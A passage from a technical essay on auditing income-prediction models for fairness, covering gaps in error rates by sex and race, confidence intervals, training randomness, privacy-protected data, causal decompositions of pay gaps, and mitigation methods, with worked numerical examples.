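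| Accuracy of a constant guess | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Share of the constant guess's mistakes that the model avoids | 37% | 28% | 34% |

Always predicting low income misclassifies every high-earning woman, yet the logistic regression is less than 4 percentage points more accurate for women. The model is least useful for Black people when judged by the mistakes it avoids compared with that constant guess, although its accuracy for them is well above average.

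### True positive rates in 1994 and 2018

The true positive rate counts only people above the income cutoff, so easy, correct predictions about people below it can't raise the rate. Ding and colleagues calculated it for boosted trees trained on their reconstruction of UCI Adult and on ACSIncome.

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
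| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The model trained on the 1994 data missed more than half of the Black people with high incomes. The 2018 file has 32 times as many records, but the model trained on it still missed 48% of the Black people with high incomes. The share of high earners correctly identified rose in both groups, probably because $50,000 was a less unusual income by then.

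### Why more data did not close the gap

More data can reduce errors in some fields, but Ding and colleagues argue that income prediction is different. After researchers found that commercial facial recognition models made many more mistakes on dark-skinned women, IBM retrained its model on more diverse photographs and reported a tenfold drop in errors for that group. A photograph usually contains enough information for a correct answer, so better training can push every group's error rate towards zero. But two people with the same age, education, occupation and hours can have incomes on opposite sides of $50,000, and no model can use those features to tell them apart.

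The Bayes error rate is the lowest error rate that any model could achieve with a given set of features. Ding and colleagues suspect that well-tuned boosted trees are close to it on ACSIncome. A later result from Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, fits this view. They trained three very different kinds of model on the Californian data and got almost the same AUC from each, with 0.896 for logistic regression, 0.903 for a neural network and 0.905 for boosted trees.

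Even a model that reached this limit would usually have unequal true positive rates. Suppose the features divide people into those with a strong record and those with a weak one. Among both Black and White people, 70% of those with a strong record and 30% of those with a weak record are above the cutoff, and the model predicts these probabilities exactly. With a decision threshold of 0.5, it classifies everyone with a strong record as above the cutoff and everyone else as below it. If 50% of White people and 30% of Black people have a strong record, the results for 1,000 people from each group are as follows.

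| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong record | 500 | 300 |
| Truly above the cutoff | 500 | 420 |
| High earners the model finds | 350 | 210 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 16% |

The model treats people with the same record identically, and more records wouldn't change any of these figures. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, analysed six simple ways in which groups can differ. The best possible model has equal error rates in only one of them, where people with the same label have the same mix of features regardless of group, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. In the census task, high-earning women and high-earning men would need the same distribution of hours, occupations and other features, which is unlikely.

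A gap in true positive rates is therefore weak evidence that a model is badly made, though the model may still be flawed. If features and income are related differently in each group, a model that ignores group membership will misjudge both groups. Checking calibration within each group can reveal this. Pfohl and colleagues add that a model can predict well on a dataset and still be wrong about the population if the dataset selectively omits people, and that auditors can't detect this from the dataset without knowing how the selection worked. UCI Adult's apparent shortage of married women may be an example of such an omission.

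### Features that predict better for one group

A feature may also be more informative about one group than another. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) measured this in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, using 2018 American Community Survey data on people who worked at least 35 hours a week all year. They predicted the logarithm of income from one feature at a time in each of the fifty states. For each group, they calculated how much the best linear model reduced the prediction error compared with guessing the average income for everybody. They divided men's reduction by women's, and White workers' by non-White workers'. A ratio of 2 means the error fell twice as much for men, or for White workers.

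| Feature | Men / women: median state (range) | White / non-White: median state (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.32 (0.58–2.02) | 0.61 (0.10–3.48) |
| Education | 0.88 (0.33–1.31) | 0.69 (0.15–1.84) |
| Being married | 1.62 (0.71–2.18) | 0.53 (0.18–2.96) |
| Being the household's reference person | 1.01 (0.37–1.81) | 0.30 (0.04–2.85) |

In California, age predicted income about twice as well for White workers as for non-White workers, with a ratio of 2.14. Han and colleagues suggest that experience raises pay by different amounts in the two groups. But California isn't typical, since in the median state age was more predictive for non-White workers. The ratio was 3.48 in Hawaii, while in North Dakota age appeared to be ten times more predictive for non-White workers.

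Part of this pattern probably comes from measuring both groups' errors against the same constant guess. A group's error then falls if the model merely corrects that guess to the group's own average. Suppose age reduces the squared error by 0.03 in both groups. White workers are the great majority, so their average is close to the state's, but the average for non-White workers is 0.3 below it on the log scale. Correcting the guess removes another 0.3² = 0.09 of their squared error. The ratio of the White reduction to the non-White reduction is then 0.03/0.12, or 0.25, although age is equally informative about both groups.

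This effect inflates the figure for whichever group is smaller, which would explain why the ratio is so low in North Dakota and so high in Hawaii, where White people are a minority. It can't explain the ratio in California, where the non-White group is smaller but age still predicted better for White workers. With all four features, California's ratio fell to 1.14, so the other features largely made up for the difference.

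The comparisons between men and women are less vulnerable to this problem because the two groups are closer in size. In most states, being married was more informative about men's incomes than women's, which agrees with earlier research that found a larger marriage premium for men. An auditor who removes marital status because it is a proxy should therefore check whether predictions get worse for men in particular.

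Han and colleagues also propose a measure that allows for some groups' incomes being harder to predict than others'. It divides the shared model's error reduction for a group, relative to a constant guess, by the reduction from a model fitted to that group alone. For example, if a group's error is 40 with the constant guess, 20 with its own model and 25 with the shared model, the shared model achieves 15/20, or 75%, of the possible reduction. A low percentage suggests that the shared model serves the group badly, while a high percentage alongside many errors suggests that the features contain too little information about the group's incomes.

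### Confidence intervals and small groups

A measured true positive rate is an estimate from a sample. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of group members in the test data who are truly above the cutoff, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| High earners in the group | Found by the model | True positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 74% |
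| 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 58.6% to 61.4% |

A group's false negative rate is calculated only from people who earn above the cutoff. Making its confidence interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many of these people. About 11% of women in UCI Adult earn above the cutoff, so an auditor needs about 450 women to get 50 high earners.

The margin of error for a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. With 50 people in one group and 5,000 in the other, the gap's margin is 13.6 points. Almost all of it comes from the smaller group, so testing more members of the larger group would hardly reduce it.

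The simple formula for a confidence interval fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model finds all 50 high earners, the formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives 93% to 100%. Ding and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method for accuracy. For gaps in selection rates, they used Newcombe's method, which combines the two groups' separate intervals.

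Margins of error also matter when comparing 1994 with 2018. In another experiment on the 1994 data, Ding and colleagues tested their models on 13,755 people. If about a tenth of them were Black and 12% of those were above the cutoff, the true positive rate for Black people would be based on only about 165 people. The 1994 gap of 11.5 points would then have a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the data can't show whether the gap has widened or narrowed since. Zhang and Chu, as well as Han and colleagues, still used the 2018 survey in 2026, so their results don't extend the comparison to later years.

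Small samples also make gaps look larger on average if the auditor ignores their direction. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) gives an example with 500 people in one group, 2,000 in the other and a true rate of 50% in both. The signed gap would average zero over many audits, but the absolute gap averages 2 points. If a second model has a true gap of 5 points, comparing the models' absolute gaps will show an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging ten such audits gives a narrower interval around the same wrong value. Reporting each gap with its sign, along with both groups' rates, avoids the problem.

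Auditors also commonly get an interval from the bootstrap, redrawing the test sample many times and recalculating the gap each time. There are several ways to turn the redraws into an interval, and the choice can change an audit's conclusion. In 2,000 simulated audits of whether updating a model had changed its gap, Ceross and Zhu replaced one standard bootstrap interval with another of the same width. Correct firm conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones also rose, from 3 to 43. The remaining audits were inconclusive.

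Combined groups need extra care because they are small and numerous. Of the 195,665 Californian records that Kher and colleagues used, only about 8,200 belonged to Black people. If an auditor sets aside a fifth of the records for testing, about 820 of them will be Black women's. If 35% of these women are above the cutoff, a true positive rate of 60% has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. In a less populous state, the estimate may be too imprecise to use. Pooling the five survey years from 2014 to 2018 would make the margin less than half as wide, but it would mix years in which $50,000 had slightly different purchasing power.

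Testing every pair of groups produces false alarms. Among the 153 pairs of race-and-sex groups, about 8 would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if the model had the same error rate for every group. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This makes each confidence interval about 1.8 times as wide, or roughly 25 percentage points either way for a group with 50 high earners. It is often better to name a few comparisons in advance, such as Black women with White men.

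These calculations also assume that the records are independent and count equally. Survey weights alone can change the result. Zhang and Chu audited predictions of employment status by sex and found an equalized odds gap of 5.15 points, just over their tolerance of 5. When they applied survey weights to the same predictions, the gap fell within the tolerance.

### Random seeds and arbitrary decisions

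Training a neural network involves random choices. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small network on ACSIncome 50 times, using the same split between training and test data. The average of the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates varied widely between runs. The F<sub>1</sub> score, a measure of overall performance that combines precision and the true positive rate, hardly changed.

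The seed controls the network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the training records. To separate their effects, Ganesh and colleagues fixed one and varied the other, recording the gap after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. When the order was the same, the gap rose and fell together across runs, with an average correlation of 0.94. When only the initial weights were the same, the correlation was 0.04. The order therefore caused nearly all of the variation, and the most recently processed records had the largest effect.

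High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income label, and the share whose predictions changed between epochs was almost twice that of any other group. Because the gap varied as much between epochs of one run as between separate runs, an auditor can estimate the variation without training more models, by testing the model after each of its later epochs. A dishonest developer could also pick the epoch with the smallest gap.

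*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (Naidu, 2026) reports results from 50 runs of a network on 50,000 records from California, Texas and New York. The demographic parity gap averaged 5.8 points by race, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and 9.7 points by sex, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the random seed also changed which people were in the test data, sampling error alone could account for most of the variation between runs.

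Decisions about individuals can still be arbitrary when the gap is stable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, uses the term *predictive multiplicity* for equally accurate models that give the same person different predictions. Two models disagree about a person when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is 80% accurate, they disagree about 40% of people when they share no mistakes, but only about 6% when they share 17 of every 20. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that, for offenders' risk scores, the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of good models, so arbitrariness may be much less severe than the worst case.

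A finished model can give different answers on different hardware because computers round numbers differently. A decision can change only if the rounding error is larger than the gap between the person's score and the decision threshold. Zhang and Chu kept the models, records and thresholds fixed on four tasks, including ACSIncome, and varied the arithmetic. Changing only how the computer multiplied and added numbers altered some individual decisions, but none of 144 audit verdicts for the conventional models. Less precise arithmetic, which developers use to save memory and time, did change some verdicts. In one set of comparisons, it changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, and none of the other 43. An auditor can avoid most such reversals by reporting a result as undecided when the interval includes the pass mark.

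### Synthetic and privacy-protected training data

Organisations that can't share personal records sometimes release synthetic ones, which a program generates to resemble the originals statistically. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested several generators on about 490,000 American Community Survey records of Black and White people in five large states. There were about ten White people for every Black person.

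Most of the generators protect privacy by adding random noise. The parameter ε limits how much any one person's record can influence the output, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With weak protection (ε = 100), the AIM generator reproduced the joint distributions of pairs of columns with an average error of 2.7% for White men and 11.0% for Black men. Random variation, which is larger in smaller groups, can explain only a little of this gap. When Andrey and colleagues fitted a separate generator to each group, the error for Black men fell to 2.9%.

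They then trained income classifiers on the synthetic records and tested them on real people's records. The table shows, in hundredths, how much lower each group's AUC was at ε = 100 than when the classifiers were trained on real records.

| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one for everyone | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.38 | 1.40 |
| AIM, one per group | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
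| PrivBayes, one for everyone | 1.53 | 1.89 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
| PrivBayes, one per group | 0.85 | 1.12 | 3.41 | 2.82 |
| MST, one for everyone | 7.91 | 10.32 | 7.98 | 9.93 |
| MST, one per group | 7.30 | 12.78 | 16.28 | 11.62 |

Losses were usually larger for Black people than for White people, but the pattern depended on the generator. With a single MST model, the simplest of the three, losses were larger for women than for men and almost the same for Black and White people. Separate AIM generators reduced the losses for every group, but separate PrivBayes and MST generators increased them for Black people, even though the synthetic records were more faithful. With strong privacy protection (ε = 1), separate AIM generators also did worse than a shared one, especially for Black women, whose loss rose from 1.91 to 2.71. The same amount of noise distorts statistics more when they are calculated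 from fewer people.

Developers can also train on real records and add the noise during training. Naidu did this with the network described above, limiting each person's influence on every training step. The figures are average demographic parity gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations over 50 runs.

| Privacy protection | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 ± 0.9 | 9.7 ± 1.2 |
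| ε = 10 | 4.2 ± 0.7 | 9.6 ± 0.8 |
| ε = 1 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 9.5 ± 0.8 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3.3 ± 2.6 | 7.9 ± 3.5 |

The smaller gaps at ε = 0.1 don't make the model fairer in any useful sense. Naidu attributes them to noise, which makes predictions less informative and so pushes the groups' selection rates together. On the COMPAS data, the same setting cut the racial gap from 24.2 to 12.7 points, but accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%. Strong noise also makes the gap in a single training run unpredictable. With an average racial gap of 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 2.6, some runs will have almost no gap and others a gap of 6 points or more, so a developer could retrain the model until it passed a fairness test.

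## Separating explained from unexplained gaps

In UCI Adult, 30% of men and 11% of women have incomes above $50,000. On average, the men work longer hours and have more education, and they are more often married. Part of the 19-point gap might disappear if an auditor compared only men and women who are alike in these ways. That part is the explained gap, and the rest is the unexplained gap. The calculation is easy once the auditor has decided which characteristics to hold equal, but researchers using this same dataset have made different choices, and their conclusions range from almost no unfair gap to a very large one.

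### Dividing a gap in two

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), note that men in UCI Adult work an average of 42.4 hours a week and women 36.4. A model that selects equal shares of both sexes must then favour women over men who work the same hours, which they call reverse discrimination. They propose removing only the part of the gap in selection rates that an "explanatory attribute", such as hours, can't account for.

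The table adapts their example, which was about university admissions, to the census task. The numbers are invented.

| | Short hours | Long hours | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Women above the cutoff | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Men | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Men above the cutoff | 25% | 45% | 41% |
| Average of the two rates | 20% | 40% | – |

The overall gap is 22 points. To find the explained part, suppose that women and men with the same hours had the same chance of a high income, equal to the average in the last row. Then 24% of women and 36% of men would be above the cutoff, because more of the men work long hours. Hours therefore explain 12 points and leave 10 unexplained. In general,

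explained gap = Σ (share of men in category i − share of women in category i) × r<sub>i</sub>,

where r<sub>i</sub> is the average of the women's and men's rates in category i. For a classifier, the auditor uses selection rates instead of the true shares above the cutoff.

The size of the explained gap depends on the choice of r<sub>i</sub>. Pooling men and women who work short hours gives a rate of 17% instead of 20%, because most of them are women, whose rate is lower. For long hours, the pooled rate is 43%. With these rates, hours would explain 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooling because it gives a category a lower rate merely for containing many women, so discrimination against women is counted as an effect of hours.

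They applied the formula to 15,696 people from UCI Adult, using one attribute at a time as the explanation. Race explained none of the gap between women and men, age and working hours explained some, and marital status and relationship explained a large part. They doubt that relationship is a legitimate explanation, since "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex, but they leave the decision to lawyers and experts in the field. The formula also works badly for relationship because hardly any women are recorded as "husband", which leaves almost no data on women to include in that category's average.

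The more characteristics an auditor matches on, the fewer people share all of them, and someone with no match can't provide any evidence of unequal treatment. Žliobaitė and colleagues dealt with this by sorting people into between 5 and 16 clusters of broadly similar people. They left sex, income, relationship, marital status and occupation out of the clustering so that the clusters wouldn't simply separate women from men.

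### The adjusted shares in UCI Adult

Salimi and colleagues made two adjustments to the raw shares. Their program looks for covariates, which could affect both sex and income or at least come before both, and mediators, through which sex could affect income.

| Share above $50,000 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11% | 30% |
| Total effect | 23% | 25% |
| Direct effect | 10% | 11% |

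For the total effect, the program sorts people into blocks with the same covariates and calculates the shares of women and men above the cutoff in each block. It then averages these shares across blocks, weighting each block the same for women as for men. For the direct effect, it also matches people on the mediators and applies one sex's mix of mediators to both. It discards any block that contains only women or only men, so the results cover only people with a counterpart of the other sex.

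A hypothetical dataset shows why the percentages change so much. In it, 45% of married people and 5% of unmarried people are above the cutoff, regardless of sex, and 62.5% of men but only 15% of women are married. The raw shares above the cutoff are then 30% for men and 11% for women, as in UCI Adult. If women make up a third of the dataset, about 47% of everyone is married. If both sexes had this overall marriage rate, about 24% of each would be above the cutoff. If both had the women's marriage rate, 11% of each would be. These figures are close to the adjusted shares in the table, which suggests that marital status accounts for most of both adjustments.

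That makes the total effect hard to accept. Nothing in the file can cause a person's sex, so adjusting for genuine covariates should leave most of the 19-point gap in place. A fall to 2 points suggests that the program treated some consequences of sex as preceding it. The program infers causal order from statistical patterns. In some cases where it can't, it adjusts for all the variables most closely linked to sex, including effects of sex. Salimi and colleagues list marital status, education and occupation as "mediators and covariates" without saying which is which. They acknowledge that the data don't meet the assumptions needed for causal conclusions.

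The program ranks the variables by "responsibility" for the difference between the groups. Marital status scores 0.58, education 0.13, capital gains 0.07, and hours and age 0.04 each. Each score measures how strongly the variable is associated with sex, as a share of the total for all the variables. The formula doesn't use income, so the 0.58 doesn't mean that marital status explains 58% of the income gap. A separate ranking does include income, and its top entry for marital status is married men with high incomes, followed by single women with low incomes.

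The 1-point direct effect is also weak evidence that women and men with similar jobs had similar pay. If a married person's label is based on the couple's joint income, as seems likely, married men and women from similar households will have similar labels however little the women earn. Matching on marital status would then remove the gap almost automatically.

*Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) reports a result that fits this suspicion. Among women in clerical jobs who worked fewer than 34.5 hours a week, it measured 21.9% favouritism towards married women and 29.3% discrimination against the others. Such a difference could easily arise if the income label included husbands' salaries, whereas employers are unlikely to pay part-time clerks so differently based on marital status.

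### Which paths are fair

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) used the same file and rejected marital status as a justification for the gap. They imagined a bank that uses predicted income to find reliable borrowers, and drew a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second.

In their graph, arrows run from sex to marital status, education, a group of work variables (occupation, hours and type of employer) and directly to income. Marital status can influence education, work and income. Education can influence work and income, and work can influence income. Age and nationality are background variables. The graph also allows for unrecorded causes shared by marital status and income, and by education and work.

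In a causal graph, any chain of arrows from sex to income is a path. Nabi and Shpitser count the direct arrow as unfair, as well as every path that goes first to marital status, even if it then continues through education or work. They permit paths that go straight from sex to education or work. A woman's shorter hours therefore count as a fair reason for a lower prediction unless they result from her marital status.

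They measured the combined effect of the unfair paths as an odds ratio. The odds of a high income are the share of people above the cutoff divided by the share at or below it, and a ratio of 1 means no effect. Their estimate of 3.16 means that a woman's odds of a high income would be about three times as high if the unfair paths worked as they do for a man, while the permitted paths stayed as they are for a woman. That would raise the share of women with high incomes from the raw 11% to roughly 28%, close to men's 30%. This conversion is approximate because the model estimates the ratio for people of the same age and nationality.

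The invented file shows how this result can coexist with a direct effect near zero. In Nabi and Shpitser's model, a path's contribution to the log odds of a high income is the product of the effects along it. Being a man raises the probability of marriage by 0.475, and marriage raises the log odds by 2.74, so the path contributes 0.475 × 2.74 = 1.30. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3.7, even though women and men of the same marital status have the same chance of a high income.

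| Paths the auditor permits | Unfair gap in the invented file | Result for UCI Adult |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 19 points |
| Education and work, but not marital status | 19 points | Odds ratio of 3.16 (Nabi and Shpitser) |
| All except the direct arrow | None | 1 point (Salimi and colleagues) |

The two analyses also use different statistical methods, so their results would not match exactly even if they permitted the same paths. But the invented file contains no such differences, and the auditor still goes from judging none of the gap unfair to judging all of it unfair when the path through marriage is no longer permitted.

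Other researchers have made choices similar to Nabi and Shpitser's about which variables count as explanations for an income gap. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) accepts type of employer, occupation, hours and education as explanations in UCI Adult, but not marriage. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) accepts working hours as a reason for different salaries and rejects the relationship variable.

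Nabi and Shpitser say that whether a path is fair depends on the use. A test of physical strength may be a fair path from sex to a hiring decision in construction but not in accounting. A lender might exclude marital status because an applicant shouldn't lose a loan for being single. Someone describing household finances would have much less reason to exclude it.

When they retrained their model to remove the unfair paths, keeping the odds ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%. Predicting "below" for everyone in the file would achieve 76%. Accuracy fell so far partly because the constrained model predicts from sex, age and nationality alone, and averages over the person's marital status, education and work. Deleting the sex column left accuracy at 82% but did not remove the unfair effect.

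### Where the graph comes from

The data can't show which causal graph is right. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a network of dependencies to UCI Adult that included an arrow from sex to race. Sex doesn't cause race, so the arrow can only reflect an association among the people in the dataset. The network is useful for seeing which columns vary together, but an auditor would be misled by reading it as a causal graph.

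Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that different causal mechanisms can produce the same statistics, so even unlimited data wouldn't distinguish them without further assumptions. Those assumptions have to come from knowledge of the subject, and some in Nabi and Shpitser's graph are debatable. The graph places marital status before education, although many people finish their education before they marry. It also has no arrow from income to marital status, although a high income may make someone more likely to marry.

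Plečko and Bareinboim connect the choice of paths to two doctrines in discrimination law. Disparate treatment corresponds to the direct arrow. Disparate impact, in its strictest form, covers every path, but a defendant can justify some of them as business necessities, depending on the facts of the case.

*Census Dataset Analysis*, a worked example of their method, splits a gap in average dollar earnings into explained and unexplained parts, rather than a gap in the share of people earning above a cutoff. It uses 20,000 records from 2018, described as covering government employees, in which men earned $15,054 more than women on average.

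| Part of the gap | Amount |
|---|---|
| Direct effect | $10,891 |
| Through family status, education and work | $5,190 |
| Differences in age, race, nationality and region | −$1,027 |
| Total | $15,054 |

The direct effect is 72% of the gap here, compared with 1 point out of 19 in Salimi and colleagues' analysis. The people, the year and the statistical methods all differ. But the outcome here is each person's own salary, so combining spouses' incomes can't hide a difference in pay. The dollar result is therefore more informative about pay, and it is another reason to distrust the near-zero direct effect in UCI Adult.

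However, the example goes too far in presenting the direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through any variable in the analysis. For instance, if men in the sample have more work experience, the effect of that experience on their pay counts as direct unless a variable in the analysis captures experience.

### How an adjustment can mislead

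Suppose an employer promotes 40 of 100 men to manager but only 20 of 100 equally qualified women. If 80% of managers and 20% of other staff have incomes above the cutoff, then 44% of the men and 32% of the women have incomes above it. Within each occupation, there is no difference between men and women. Occupation therefore explains the whole 12-point gap, even though the gap exists only because the employer discriminated in promotions.

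Adjusting can also hide unequal pay among people who were promoted. If women had to be better than men to become managers, the average female manager would be more capable than the average male one. Equal salaries would then mean the women were underpaid for their ability, but an auditor without a measure of ability would see equal treatment.

Leaving out a real difference causes the opposite error. Suppose 50% of people with long experience and 20% of those with little earn above the cutoff, regardless of sex. If 60% of men and 40% of women have long experience, then 38% of men and 32% of women earn above the cutoff. In a dataset without a column for experience, the 6-point gap looks unexplained, although men and women with the same experience are equally likely to earn above the cutoff.

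Recording work experience wouldn't settle whether a pay gap is fair. A woman may have less experience because an employer discriminated against her by refusing to hire her, or because she left work to care for children. Whether the second reason is unfair, and who is responsible if it is, are questions about society that we can't answer by comparing salaries.

The standard example of this problem is the 1973 admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. In the version that Salimi and colleagues analysed, the university admitted 46% of men and 30% of women. After they adjusted for department, the figures were 27% for men and 32% for women. The gap reversed because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Plečko and Bareinboim comment that the university may be innocent even if society gave women the wrong incentives when they chose a department.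 The adjusted figures are right for judging admissions decisions, but not for judging whether women had equal opportunities before they applied.

An auditor who wants to know whether an income classifier treats similar records alike should adjust for hours and occupation. Someone asking how unequal women's and men's incomes are should start with the unadjusted gap. It is safest to publish the unadjusted gap first and then show how it changes as each explanatory variable is added, so that readers who reject one variable can still use the other results.

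### What the survey leaves out

Neither UCI Adult nor ACSIncome includes years of experience, time in the current job or the identity of the employer. UCI Adult puts all executives and managers in one occupational group, so the owner of a small shop and the head of a large company can count as having the same occupation.

Another missing variable is the number of weeks worked. Both files give weekly hours, but the label is annual income, so a person who worked 40 hours a week for six months looks the same as one who did so all year. The related Census-Income (KDD) file does record weeks, and Le Quy and colleagues found that women in it worked less than half the year more often than men did. Among people who worked all 52 weeks, however, about five times as many men as women had high incomes, partly because more men than women worked all year.

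Adding columns to the comparison can narrow or widen the unexplained gap. For example, if women in an occupation have more experience than men, accounting for experience raises the women's expected incomes and widens the gap. The unexplained gap is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on discrimination.

### Classifier gaps and pay gaps

In the third quarter of 2026, median weekly pay for full-time workers was $1,135 for women and $1,359 for men, or about 84 cents for every dollar, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited in USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women* reports that the annual ratio for people who worked full time all year was also 84 cents in 2025, after falling in each of the two previous years. Neither ratio compares people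 who do the same work, so these are raw gaps too.

The same earnings ratio can produce different gaps in the census task. If women's incomes were 84% of men's at every rank, a perfect classifier's demographic parity gap at $50,000 would be the share of men with incomes between $50,000 and about $59,500. The gap would be wide in a group where many men have incomes in that range and close to zero where few do.

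Turning scores into yes-or-no predictions distorts the comparison further. *Mind the Gap* (2024) divides the gap in a classifier's decisions into a part that comes from the scores and a part that the decision threshold adds. If every woman scored 0.49 and every man 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 would turn a 2-point difference in scores into a 100-point difference in selection rates. If the scores were 0.51 and 0.99 instead, the selection rates would be equal.

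Even a dollar gap between closely matched people would not measure pay discrimination. In a passage that Nabi and Shpitser quote, a US appeals court said the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different sex or race and everything else had been the same. Answering it requires knowing what a particular employer decided and how it treated comparable employees. Payroll and personnel records can contain that information, but the census files don't.

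## Reducing the gaps and counting the cost

A developer who wants to reduce a gap can change the data before training, the objective during training, or the model's decisions after training. All three usually reduce accuracy. The size of the loss and whom it affects depend on the fairness criterion and on what else the developer trains the model to optimize.

### Before training: fair representations

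Zemel and colleagues' method, which replaces each person's record with probabilities over a small number of prototypes, has four steps:

1. Place the prototypes at random among the records, and give each one a score between 0 and 1 for high income.
2. Measure each person's distance to every prototype, and convert the distances into probabilities that add up to 1, with nearer prototypes getting more.
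3. Calculate a parity penalty (the differences between women's and men's average probabilities), a reconstruction penalty (how badly the prototypes reproduce the original records) and a prediction penalty (how badly they predict income).
4. Add the penalties, using weights that the developer chooses, and adjust the prototypes and their scores to lower the total. Repeat from step 2 until it stops falling.

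Suppose three prototypes have scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and a woman's probabilities for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Her predicted score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.33. If women and men have the same average probability for every prototype, they also have the same average predicted score.

However, equal average scores don't guarantee equal selection rates. If every woman scored 0.4, while half of the men scored 0.1 and half 0.7, both averages would be 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 would select half of the men and none of the women.

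### During training: the reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues published the reductions method in 2018. It turns the training of a fair model into a series of ordinary training runs in which some decisions cost more than others. For demographic parity, the steps are:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and measure its gap.
2. Put a penalty on the gap, and raise it for as long as the gap exceeds the developer's limit.
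3. Convert the penalty into a cost for each record. If the model selects too many men, selecting a man costs a little extra and selecting a woman costs a little less.
4. Retrain the classifier with these costs, and return to step 2.
5. After many rounds, combine the classifiers by picking one at random for each new person.

A simpler version, grid search, tries a range of fixed penalties and keeps the best single model.

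Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the reductions method minimizes the share of mistakes plus 0.1 times the gap in selection rates. Selecting one more man widens the gap, which adds as much to the total as a fifth of a mistake. If a man has a 55% chance of being above the income cutoff, selecting him adds the equivalent of 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 mistakes on average and rejecting him adds 0.55, so rejecting him is better. For a woman with the same chance, selection adds only 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, because it narrows the gap. The break-even chance is 60% for men and 40% for women. If the model knows everyone's sex and estimates the chances well, the reductions method therefore applies separate decision thresholds to men and women.

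### After training: separate decision thresholds

The post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro sets such thresholds directly, without changing the trained model. The developer calculates each group's selection rate and error rates at every possible threshold, keeps the combinations of thresholds that satisfy the fairness criterion, and picks the one with the fewest mistakes. If no combination satisfies the criterion exactly, the method decides some borderline cases at random.

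The calibrated model from the section on metrics gave a score of 0.55 to 500 of the 1,000 men and 120 of the 1,000 women, and 0.05 to everyone else. The table shows who gains and who loses under three corrections, compared with a single threshold of 0.5.

| | One threshold | Demographic parity, best accuracy | Demographic parity, best balanced accuracy | Equal opportunity, best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
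| Men selected | 500 | 120 | 500 | 327 |
| Women selected | 120 | 120 | 500 | 120 |
| High-earning men found, of 300 | 275 | 66 | 275 | 180 |
| High-earning women found, of 110 | 66 | 66 | 85 | 66 |
| Accuracy | 82.6% | 80.7% | 65.5% | 81.7% |

The most accurate way to achieve demographic parity is to select fewer men, because rejecting a man with a score of 0.55 adds an average of only 0.1 mistakes, whereas selecting a woman with a score of 0.05 adds 0.9. Each man with a score of 0.55 now has only a 24% chance of selection, so 380 men lose a positive prediction, 209 of whom earn more than $50,000, and no woman gains one.

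The result reverses if the developer maximizes balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of low earners whom the model classifies correctly. Because high earners are scarce in this example, missing one now lowers the score nearly four times as much as a false positive does. The best solution selects 380 more women and no fewer men, but only 19 of the additional women are above the cutoff. If the people selected receive loans, many of the other 361 women may struggle to repay them.

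Equal opportunity also works by taking positive predictions away from men. In total, 173 men lose one, including 95 high earners, and no additional high-earning women are identified. Under equalized odds, the most accurate solution is to predict that nobody is a high earner, which is correct for 79.5% of people.

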